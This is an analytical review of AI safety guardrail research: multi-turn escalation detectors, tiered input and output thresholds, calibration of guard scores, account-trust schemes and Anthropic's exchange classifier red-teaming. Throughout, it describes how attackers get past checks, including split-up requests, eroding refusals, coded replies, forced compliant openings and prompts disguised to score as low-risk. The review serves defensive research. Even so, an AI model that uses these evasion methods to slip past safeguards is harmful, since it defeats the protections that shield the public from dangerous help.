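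The third signal rises when the model refuses less often. A keyword list labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the framework fits a straight line to the labels in a sliding window, six turns wide by default. A logistic function converts the slope into a number that is 0.5 when refusals are steady and higher when they are falling. A wider window makes the slope less noisy but delays detection. The keyword list is also crude. When Mishra and colleagues compared its results with Llama Guard 3's safety labels on 200 excerpts, the two agreed only 11.5% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because Llama Guard labels unsafe content rather than refusals, but agreement this low is still a concern.

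The framework combines the signals in a weighted sum:

session risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulated information + 0.20 × change in refusals

With drift at 0.4, accumulated information at 0.42 and steady refusals, the sum is 0.43, just under the default warning level of 0.45. If refusals start to fall and the refusal signal rises to 0.7, the sum becomes 0.47 and the framework issues a warning. The weights are adjustable, so a company whose chatbot handles staff records could put more weight on accumulated information.

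Mishra and colleagues propose that once the score reaches the threshold, the pipeline first warns the user and asks what they intend. It can then add friction, such as another authentication step or a smaller set of searchable documents. It can also route the conversation to a more conservative model or a stricter system prompt, at which point session risk starts to affect the answers. If the risk persists, the pipeline ends the session and writes an audit record. Their experiments measure only detection, so they don't show whether any of these actions reduces harm.

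### Results on harmless twins

Conversation length can make a detector look much better than it is. In CoSafe, a collection of test conversations, every gradually escalating attack had three user turns and every other case had one, so a detector that only counted turns would get a perfect score.

Mishra and colleagues therefore built CRA-Bench, which has 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and half are harmless counterparts on the same topics. The conversations cover three patterns: splitting up a forbidden request, wearing down refusals, and collecting information about a target. To test whether detectors had just learned the original wording, the team made a second version with the same structure, using GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to paraphrase the templates.

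They report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a result below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless conversations higher than harmful ones. AUROC measures only ranking, not performance at a particular threshold.

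Besides the weighted sum, the table includes CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes the three signals and five other measurements turn by turn. CRA-Net DA is a version with extra training to stop it relying on features specific to one kind of attack. To measure false-positive rates, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a separate validation set.

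| Detector | AUROC, original wording | False positives, original wording | AUROC, paraphrased | False positives, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum did only slightly better than chance overall. It ranked conversations well when the attack was a split-up request or pressure against refusals, but its AUROC on information gathering was 0.159. The matched harmless conversations for that pattern asked about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, whose biographies are full of names and places, so these conversations appeared to disclose more than the harmful ones.

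CRA-Net's drop from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that it had partly memorised the templates. The model also did badly on attack patterns missing from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues left out one pattern and tested on it, AUROC on the original wording was 1.000 for pressure against refusals, but 0.447 for split-up requests and 0.000 for information gathering. Training on four of the five patterns in an expanded benchmark raised the average AUROC on the omitted pattern to only 0.628.

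GPT-4o-mini, given only the transcript and a prompt, separated the two groups perfectly. On the expanded benchmark, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, also given whole transcripts, reached 0.996 and 0.992 without any training on it. These scores are probably high partly because the synthetic harm is easy to spot once the pieces are together. In the example template for split-up requests, the last message asks the model to combine them. None of the comparison systems is a text classifier that reads each turn separately, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm a good single-turn check would miss.

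### Ordinary chats and human-written attacks

The harmless twins are deliberately difficult, so Mishra and colleagues also tested about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that users shared. With thresholds set on the expanded benchmark to catch 90% of harmful cases, CRA-Net flagged 80% of these ordinary conversations and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. They then chose new thresholds to limit false positives on ShareGPT. With its new threshold, CRA-Net DA flagged none of the ordinary conversations and caught every harmful one in the benchmark's test set. They recommend this setting for deployment.

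There are good reasons to doubt that result. Recall reportedly rose from 90% to 100% when the threshold was raised from 0.476 to 0.492. Raising the threshold can't increase recall for the same model on the same conversations, so these figures are inconsistent. Mishra and colleagues also measured false positives on the same ShareGPT conversations they had used to choose the threshold. And for the threshold from the original benchmark, they report CRA-Net DA's false-positive rate on ShareGPT as zero in the text but 60% in the table.

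The test on human-written conversations is more informative. It has 750 escalating attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on the paraphrased synthetic data, reached an AUROC of 0.919, and CRA-Net DA reached 0.929. Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and didn't share topics, so this test may be easier than telling twins apart. Still, it shows that some of what CRA-Net learned from templates applies to human-written attacks.

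CRA-Net's ranking transferred much better than its threshold. At the threshold from the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. An operator could choose a new threshold, but one that caught 90% of the attacks would also flag 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

The figures contain another inconsistency. The paper lists Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate at 90% recall as 100%, but a detector that had to flag every harmless conversation to reach 90% recall couldn't have an AUROC above 0.95.

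Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net DA when an operator needs a score at every turn, an explanation of which signal rose, or a faster check. CRA-Net itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its three main signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn, not much less than the 84 milliseconds Llama Guard 3 took to read the whole transcript. The time per turn also rises to 1.7 seconds at 128 turns, because the framework recomputes the signals over the growing conversation. A good classifier that reads the whole transcript seems the better starting point unless an operator needs the explanations.

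### Evidence from earlier conversations

A classifier that reads only the current conversation can't use warning signs from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model, trained for safety reasoning, that writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT receives these notes, called safety summaries, only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. This time limit works like a crude form of decay, in which a note keeps its full weight until it expires.

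The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, related updates improved safe responses by 16% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

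Errors in a note could affect every later conversation that uses it. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make everyday chats worse, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate. A misleading note might harm a novelist who researched poisonings last week and asks about cleaning products today, and such cases would barely change an average over everyday chats.

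In May 2026, OpenAI said it might explore extending these methods to biology and cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) listed better handling of context across conversations among the new protections against cyber abuse. It doesn't specify whether these protections use the same kind of notes. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no separate figure for the effect of cross-conversation context.

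### Account risk and user trust

An account's record can make checks stricter or looser. *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) proposes loosening them for trusted users, such as a police officer who needs information about how criminals work but gets the same refusals as everyone else. In this design, content that fails the safety check still gets through if the user's trust score reaches a threshold, which rises for more sensitive queries. The score also determines how much detail the model can draw from a knowledge base with several levels of confidentiality.

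Part of the trust score comes from the user's behaviour:

direct trust = (g + c + 1) / (g + nu + 2)

Here g and u are the numbers of recent safe and unsafe messages, with older messages counting for less. The variable c is a bonus for messages that resemble the user's previous ones, and n makes each unsafe message count more. Without the bonus and the decay, a new user starts at 0.5, and eight safe messages raise the score to 0.9. If n is 5, one unsafe message then lowers it to 0.6.

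The rest of the score comes from an outside authority, such as an employer that confirms the user's job. Hu and colleagues rank these authorities. If the authority has a low ranking, or the user's direct trust is below a set level, the score uses only the user's behaviour. If the authority has the top ranking, the score uses only its assessment.

People can fake or buy trust. By the formula above, three harmless messages raise a new user's score to 0.8, and 18 raise it to 0.95. Decay makes this harder, because if each message counts for 0.9 times as much as the next one, g can't exceed 10 and the score stays below 0.92. But decay doesn't help against someone who steals or buys an account with a good record. Theft is especially serious under the rule for top-ranked authorities, because a thief using a police officer's account would keep the officer's trust whatever the thief asked.

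Another problem is that Hu and colleagues let an authority report social reputation and family background, along with job title and past credibility. Making access to information depend on someone's family would be hard to justify even if family background predicted misuse.

Faking trust does less damage when an account's record can only make checks stricter, because an attacker with a clean new account still gets the standard checks. OpenAI's conservative refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts works this way. In cybersecurity, it rules out most of the dual-use help (help that could serve either defence or attack) that the standard policy allows. OpenAI has also expanded the context that its monitoring systems use for high-risk users.

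According to the system card, repeated attempts to chain exploits together or get practical help with biological or chemical harm can count against an account. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, restrict some capabilities, or suspend the account. It loosens its safeguards only through separate programmes for verified users, which still monitor use and block the most dangerous help.

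Account risk is harder to assess when many people share one account. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's API may send thousands of people's requests through a single account, so one abusive user could raise the risk score for everyone. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against an abusive user instead of the whole app. Some requests arrive with no persistent conversation identifier. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model can still check these requests one at a time, but it can't link them into a sequence. The same limit would apply to a misuse monitor without identifiers.

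## Setting output strictness by input risk score

Once a pipeline has a risk estimate for a request, a short algorithm can turn it into an output policy. This version has three tiers and uses scores between 0 and 1:

1. Score the prompt, or the conversation so far, before the main model answers.
2. If the input scores 0.9 or more, refuse it or send it to a fallback model, and stop there.
3. Otherwise, generate an answer.
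4. Set the output threshold to 0.5 if the input scored at least 0.3, and to 0.8 if it scored less.
5. Score the answer. Deliver it if it falls below the threshold, and block or escalate it if it doesn't.

An operator could replace these placeholder numbers with values from the Bayesian formula or from tuning on labelled traffic. A tiered gate simplifies the last two steps by scanning answers only in the middle tier.

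The middle tier should hold prompts risky enough to justify a closer look, and these aren't always the ones the classifier is least sure about. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt when the probability that it is unsafe reaches 0.43. It sends other prompts to review only if no label has a probability above 0.55. A prompt rated 30% unsafe and 70% safe therefore passes without review. Even if the main model refused nine in ten such prompts, the remaining 3% risk would exceed the 2% blocking cutoff in the earlier worked example.

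### Stepped tiers or a sliding threshold

The output threshold could also vary continuously with input risk. With the worked example's score distributions, the ideal threshold is 2.73 for a prompt with a 0.05% chance of a harmful answer, 2.27 at 0.2% and 1.73 at 1%. The three-tier policy used 2.27 for the whole middle tier.

Using one threshold for a whole tier loses more when risk varies more within the tier. Suppose half the prompts in the middle tier carry a 0.05% risk and the other half 0.35%, so the average is still 0.2%. Giving each half its own threshold would catch 46 harmful answers instead of 45 and block 317 harmless ones instead of 339, reducing the tier's combined loss by about 10%. Going from a single threshold to three tiers had already cut the loss across all traffic by 28%, so in this example most of the benefit comes from the first few tiers.

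Tiers are also easier to check than a sliding threshold. The operator needs only the average harm rate in each tier, and can estimate it by labelling a sample of answers. At a harm rate of 0.2%, 5,000 labelled answers would include about ten harmful ones, which is enough for a rough estimate. A sliding threshold needs an accurate probability of harm at every input score, including scores that few prompts receive.

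The drawback of tiers is that the output threshold jumps at each boundary. Under the algorithm above, prompts scoring 0.29 and 0.31 get thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, although they may differ by a single word. The filter could block a harmless user over a trivial choice of phrasing, and an attacker who finds the boundary gains a lot by staying just below it. An operator could soften the jump by measuring harm in tiers and then drawing a smooth curve through the resulting thresholds.

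### Why the output score must be graded and calibrated

An output scanner that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be made stricter when a prompt looks risky. A scanner that returns a numerical score may be little better if nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, because lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would then block few additional outputs.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, detecting prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions. They tested detectors on 47,611 examples. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks, and the missed attacks had an average score of 0.011. Given that average, at most 4% of them can have scored 0.3 or more, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 would have caught very few of them.

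Operators often try to fix such scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind each score by a constant fitted on labelled data. The scaling raised the missed attacks' average score to 0.29. But it does not change the order of the cases, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks still produces the same false positives as before.

Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. TypeSafe trains it specifically to give probabilities that software can act on. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev missed 65% of the attacks, giving them an average score of 0.163. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, was 0.54, about the same as the rescaled Prompt Guard's 0.57. Attacks made up 88% of this test set, so the size of the error wouldn't carry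 over to ordinary traffic. Still, the result shows that an operator shouldn't assume a score is a usable probability because the vendor trained the model to produce one.

The same score can also mean different things for different harms. *PGuard* calibrates a separate threshold for each risk category at each stage. In one configuration, its five cybersecurity categories have thresholds of 10% to 87% for prompts and 29% to 65% for answers. Setting every output threshold to 50% after a suspicious prompt would make the check more lenient in four of those five categories. A linked policy should instead lower each category's threshold from its calibrated value.

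### FlexGuard's severity score

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter guard model to directly output a score from 0 to 100 for a prompt, or for a prompt with its answer. The scale has five 20-point bands: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme severity.

Most public training data has only safe-or-unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues asked a larger language model to score each example using written criteria. Some of its scores contradicted the original labels, and the researchers therefore rescaled the scores of safe examples to between 0 and 40 and those of unsafe examples to between 40 and 100. A score of 70 becomes 28 if the example is labeled safe and 82 if it is labeled unsafe.

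They first trained the guard to imitate these scores along with written reasons, then used reinforcement learning. The reward for each example was +1 or −1 for the risk category, plus this term for the score:

score reward = 2 − 4 × (error / largest possible error)

A score close to the correct one therefore receives a higher reward than one far from it, which a reward for the right category alone can't achieve. Without the score term, the guard's average F1 on answers fell from 80.3 to 65.8. The training scores also need to reflect actual severity. A simpler version trained on artificial graded scores, drawn at random around the binary labels, reached only 58.5, compared with 64.6 for a version trained on the binary labels.

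An operator chooses the strictness by setting a threshold. The suggested thresholds are 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, but the operator can instead fit one to a small labelled set. Ding and colleagues compared guards on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, which people had checked and sorted into the five severity bands. Under strict rules, only benign items count as safe, while loose rules also allow items of low and moderate severity.

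The table gives F1 scores for answers, with FlexGuard's thresholds fitted to labelled data. The last row is calculated from the share of harmful items in the benchmark, which is 50%, 37.5% and 25% under the three sets of rules.

| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5, given the rules in its prompt | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
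| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| WildGuard | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell 16 points, from 83.0 under strict rules to 67.1 under loose ones, while FlexGuard's fell 6 points, from 84.0 to 78.3. Part of each drop comes from the benchmark, because F1 tends to fall when fewer items count as harmful. But both guards faced the same change, and FlexGuard's score fell much less.

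The comparison is less fair to some of the other models. WildGuard's strict and moderate results match those of a check that flags everything, which suggests that Ding and colleagues' procedure gave it a threshold near zero. Given the benchmark's proportions, WildGuard's loose threshold would have beaten its moderate one even under moderate rules. So its apparent collapse is probably due at least as much to poor threshold selection as to the guard itself. FlexGuard's average lead over GPT-5 on answers is 2.9 points, or 3.7%, although the figure in the paper's text is 9.64%.

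FlexGuard applies one strictness threshold to every request in a deployment, perhaps 20 for a children's app or 60 for a fiction-writing tool. The design would also let an operator use 60 after ordinary prompts and 20 after suspicious ones, but this would create two complications. First, the score measures severity, so 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm, and the operator would need labelled traffic to work out how strongly each score indicates harm. In the Bayesian rule, severity relates more naturally to k, the penalty for a miss, than to the probability. Second, FlexGuard already reads the prompt when it scores an answer, so adjusting the threshold for the same prompt could count its risk twice.

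There appears to be no published test of an output threshold that varies continuously with each request's input risk. The case for such a threshold rests on the mathematics and on indirect evidence, including tests of tiered gates.

### A tiered gate built on Jev

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, compared a tiered gate with a plain input gate, using Jev for both the input and output checks. Their 970 prompts included 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as "What is suicide?" The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny by current standards, and its answers were capped at 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words.

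The input gate blocked prompts that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The tiered gate blocked prompts at 0.90 or more and passed those below 0.30 with no further check. For the rest, Jev scored the answer without the prompt, and the gate blocked answers at 0.5 or more. Cognetti and Krishnamachari generated each answer once and reused it for every policy, so differences between the policies come only from the filtering.

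| Policy | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | Answers reviewed (of 970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Input gate | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) | 0 |
| Tiered gate | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) | 79 (8.1%) |
| Tiered gate with the review switched off | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) | 0 |

The tiered gate refused 17 fewer harmless prompts than the input gate but answered 23 more harmful ones. Which gate is better depends on how often real users write prompts like XSTest's harmless ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, answering a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and both gates pass all other harmless prompts. The tiered gate is then better only if more than about 2.4% of harmless requests resemble the ones in XSTest.

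Most of the difference between the two gates comes from their input thresholds rather than from reviewing answers. Without the review, the tiered gate is just an input gate with a threshold of 0.9, and it already refuses far fewer harmless prompts. Adding the review blocked 13 more answers, seven to harmful prompts (19% of those reviewed) and six to harmless prompts (14%). A block therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, so it barely changes the odds that the prompt was harmful.

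The reviewer may have been better than this suggests, because a harmful prompt doesn't always get a harmful answer. The study counts a prompt as answered if no filter blocked it and the reply contained none of 14 refusal phrases. One researcher read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. The same researcher judged that seven of the 13 answers blocked in review were harmful and six were safe. Nobody checked the 66 answers that the reviewer released, so the share of harmful answers it caught is unknown.

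The review helped in some cases and failed in others. The question about suicide scored 0.59 at the input, so the plain gate refused it, but the tiered gate delivered the answer because it scored only 0.03. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer 0.80, so both gates refused a legitimate sports question. The prompt "Where can I find people to shoot?" scored 0.78, but its answer scored 0.01. Either the small model wrote a harmless answer, or the answer was harmful but scored low because the reviewer scored it without the question.

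### Tuning the thresholds together

The original settings didn't allow a fair comparison because the two gates refused different shares of harmless prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari therefore retuned both gates to the same refusal rates. For the tiered gate, they searched jointly over the lower and upper input thresholds and the output threshold.

| Test | Policy | Thresholds | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
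|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, 4% limit | Input gate | 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| All prompts, 4% limit | Tiered gate | 0.60, 0.80, 0.45 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| All prompts, 10% limit | Input gate | 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| All prompts, 10% limit | Tiered gate | 0.45, 0.55, 0.15 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Held-out prompts, 10% limit | Input gate | 0.44 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Held-out prompts, 10% limit | Tiered gate | 0.45, 0.45, none | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0% |

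At the 4% limit, the input gate answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, fewer than the 5.6% the original tiered gate had answered. Joint tuning lowered the tiered gate's rate to 3.9%, but its lead over the input gate was only about five of the 720 prompts. Tuning also narrowed the middle tier from 0.30–0.90 to 0.60–0.80, so the tuned gate reviewed fewer answers. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari instead maximised the average F1 over harmful and harmless prompts, the best tiered settings scored 0.951 and the best single threshold 0.949.

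These gains come from choosing and testing thresholds on the same prompts, which favours the policy with more settings to adjust. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%, the advantage disappeared. The tiered gate's two input thresholds were both 0.45, which left no middle tier and made it an ordinary input gate. The refusal rate also exceeded the 10% limit, with 14 of the 100 held-out harmless prompts refused.

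That result is weak evidence against tiered gates in general, because it comes from one random split and covers only the 10% limit. The tiered gate had its larger lead at the 4% limit, which had no held-out test. Still, an operator with a few hundred labelled prompts should probably tune a single input threshold first and add the middle tier only if it helps on fresh data.

Operators can automate such a search. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tried all 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter settings around Mistral-7B, an older open model. The optimisation tool Optuna then found settings about as good in roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir mentions policies that depend on the user or context as a possible extension but doesn't test them.

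The experiment also shows how a small sample can mislead a search. Its "strict" filter blocks at 0.8 and its "mild" filter at 0.5, so the "mild" filter is the tighter one. Yet with no safety instructions, 44% of malware requests succeeded under the tighter filter, compared with 38% under the looser one. With only 50 prompts in each test, this difference is probably due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the same classifier filters the answers and grades the results. The tighter filter replaces every answer that scores 0.5 or more with a refusal, but the classifier still graded about 90% of the jailbreak attempts as successful. This suggests the classifier was reacting to the prompts and marking refusals as harmful. A search guided by those grades would tune the pipeline to the classifier's mistakes.

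### Using input risk to change how the model answers

A system can also use input risk earlier, while the main model is writing. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to the main model's last layer and uses it to choose among three ways of responding. If the classifier assigns a high probability of harm to a prompt, the system returns a fixed refusal. If it assigns a high probability of safety, a hardened copy of the model answers. If the two probabilities are close, the original and hardened models write the answer together.

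The hardened copy is fine-tuned on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary ones that preserve its general abilities. In about half of the harmful examples, the answer has already begun to comply, and the copy learns to refuse from there. This matters because safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer, so a model that has started to comply may continue.

For uncertain prompts, the system compares the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). If they are similar, it samples the token from a weighted average of the two. If they differ sharply, it uses the token the hardened model rates most likely, on the assumption that the original model may be about to produce harmful text. This works somewhat like an output check that runs at every token and changes the answer instead of blocking it.

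On Llama-3-8B, an older open model, Fang and colleagues report that five kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 7% and 23% of the time without a defence and at most 0.2% with SafeThinker. On Qwen2.5-7B, one kind still succeeded 9.4% of the time with SafeThinker. Llama-3's performance on ordinary tasks fell modestly, from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10 on a general conversation test and from 97% to 93% accuracy on database queries. Another language model judged whether attacks had succeeded, so the very low rates depend on its accuracy.

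*HiRoute* (2026) uses input risk similarly, but without a second model. For risky prompts only, it steers the answer towards safety by adding learned vectors to the model's context, mixed according to the predicted type of harm. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) changes the prompt itself. It scores the original prompt and several rewrites that remove the surrounding story or framing. If a prompt falls in the middle band and its rewrites look riskier overall, the main model receives the riskiest rewrite with a warning. Otherwise, it receives the original prompt with a warning.

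An operator can combine these methods with an output scanner, but doing so changes the risk estimate. If a hardened model answers the suspicious prompts, fewer of those answers will be harmful, so output thresholds set for the original model would be too strict.

### A minimum check for every tier

Every design that relaxes output checks after a low-risk prompt has the weakness seen in the worked example, where the answers to disguised prompts got the lightest scan. These designs may therefore apply the fewest checks to attackers who are skilled at disguising their prompts.

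The Jev study couldn't measure this directly because none of its prompts were jailbreaks. Even so, its published counts imply that 11 of the 40 harmful prompts answered under the original tiered gate had scored below 0.30, although they were undisguised. Their answers reached the user without any output check. The joint search allowed only one output threshold, so it couldn't test a light scan for low-risk prompts alongside a stricter one for the middle tier.

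SafeThinker provides better evidence, from attacks that force the model to start a compliant answer. Its classifier often rates these attacks as benign. When Fang and colleagues let the original model answer the prompts rated benign, the attacks succeeded 38% to 43% of the time. Sending those prompts to the hardened model cut this to between 3% and 6%. Using the hardened model for all traffic, with no input classifier, lowered the rate to 0.6%, though some other jailbreaks then succeeded more often. Against these attacks, hardening the model that answered prompts rated benign mattered more than classifying prompts correctly.

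Another possible remedy is to widen the middle tier, but the tier can then cover nearly every input. Lan and colleagues built gates that settled confident cases automatically and sent uncertain ones to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, every gate had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to review, because many of the missed attacks had confidently low scores. The pipelines then blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs, largely because the reviewer's threshold was extremely strict. A different reviewer could reduce those false positives, but it couldn't catch attacks that the gate never sent to it.

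A minimum scan avoids this dependence on the input score by checking every answer. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for image generators that uses one. The system blocks unsafe prompts, adjusts the internal representation of risky ones and leaves benign ones alone. It then checks every image about halfway through generation. Across five image models, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely. The system blocked or altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for conventional filters on the prompt and the finished image. The experiment compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the universal check contributed.

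The operator must still decide how strict the minimum should be. In the worked example, the low-risk tier had a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer and an output threshold of 3.27. An operator worried about disguised attacks might set the threshold as if the risk were three times as high, which lowers it to 2.90. On past traffic, the scan would then catch 52 of the tier's 97 harmful answers instead of 38, but it would block about 1,810 harmless answers instead of 529. That is 91 more harmless answers blocked for each additional harmful answer caught, which exceeds the operator's limit of 50. The stricter setting is justified only if attackers are in fact disguising harmful requests so that they score as low-risk.

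The operator could limit the extra false positives by applying the stricter minimum only to the worst harms, such as help with biological weapons, where a miss does far more damage. The minimum scan can also reveal when attackers change tactics. If it starts flagging more answers to prompts that the input classifier rated as safe, the operator has a reason to review those prompts and tighten the tier's threshold.

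## Letting the output scanner read the conversation

A harmful answer can look innocent without the question and score close to zero, so a stricter output threshold can't catch it. An operator can instead let the scanner read the conversation and evaluate each part of the answer in that context.

### What the answer alone can hide

The reply "the second one, but use twice as much" is harmless after a question about two cake recipes but not after one about two poisons. A scanner that reads only the reply can't tell these cases apart, however well trained it is. Ordinary conversations contain many replies like this, and attackers can produce them on purpose by getting the model to answer in a code defined in the prompt.

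Another kind of attack scatters a harmful request through a long, mostly harmless prompt, so that the parts come together only in the reply. The input classifier may miss the request, but if the model answers in plain language, an output scanner can still recognise the harm without seeing the prompt. Separate checks are more likely to miss the attack when the reply is also disguised, because neither the prompt nor the reply looks harmful by itself.

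*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, in which an input classifier read only the prompt and an output scanner read only the reply. To partly make up for this, the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise make the reply unreadable without the prompt. This protected the output scanner only when the input classifier recognised the attempt, and Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests could get past it.

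Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the checks may therefore receive wrong instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

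### How the exchange classifier works

Llama Guard and the later guard in *WildGuard* (2024) both read the user's request before the response they had to judge. In January 2026, Anthropic reported replacing its separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, and compared how well the two systems withstood paid attackers.

The exchange classifier scores the prompt, then rescores the whole exchange with each new batch of tokens. The answer stops if a score reaches the threshold. The classifier saves its computations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

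Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help against requests split into scattered pieces, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its reply, and the result resembles the coded text that input classifiers learn to block. They had their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, read the exchange as it grew, with no special training for the new role.

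Since any batch can stop an answer, a long answer gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. Setting the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of about a million logged ChatGPT interactions, accounts for this if live answers are about as long as those in the dataset.

Stopping an answer partway also depends on the surrounding software. In the earlier system, a bug let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output scanner had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to this bug.

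### Testing the red-teaming result

Anthropic compared the two systems by offering rewards for universal jailbreaks. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer got at least half the score that an automated grader gave a model without safeguards.

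| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
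| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half the older system's, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. That chance rises to about one in four after allowing for uncertainty in the older rate, which was estimated from only 13 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the older system's to about twice as high.

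These calculations also treat queries as independent, although one skilled attacker may find several related vulnerabilities. Anthropic's two later systems also read the exchange. Including them gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which would happen about one time in 20 if the rate hadn't changed. That is stronger evidence of an improvement, but those systems also had newer classifiers, and their attackers worked under different reward rules.

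The two systems in the table also guarded different models, which weakens the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues believe this matters little because the earlier work found that classifiers provided most of the protection. In that work, safety training alone reduced the success rate of a sample of attacks from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. But those figures come from one model, so they don't show how two models compare. Claude Opus 4 may have been harder to trick than Sonnet 3.7, or better at following a complicated disguise.

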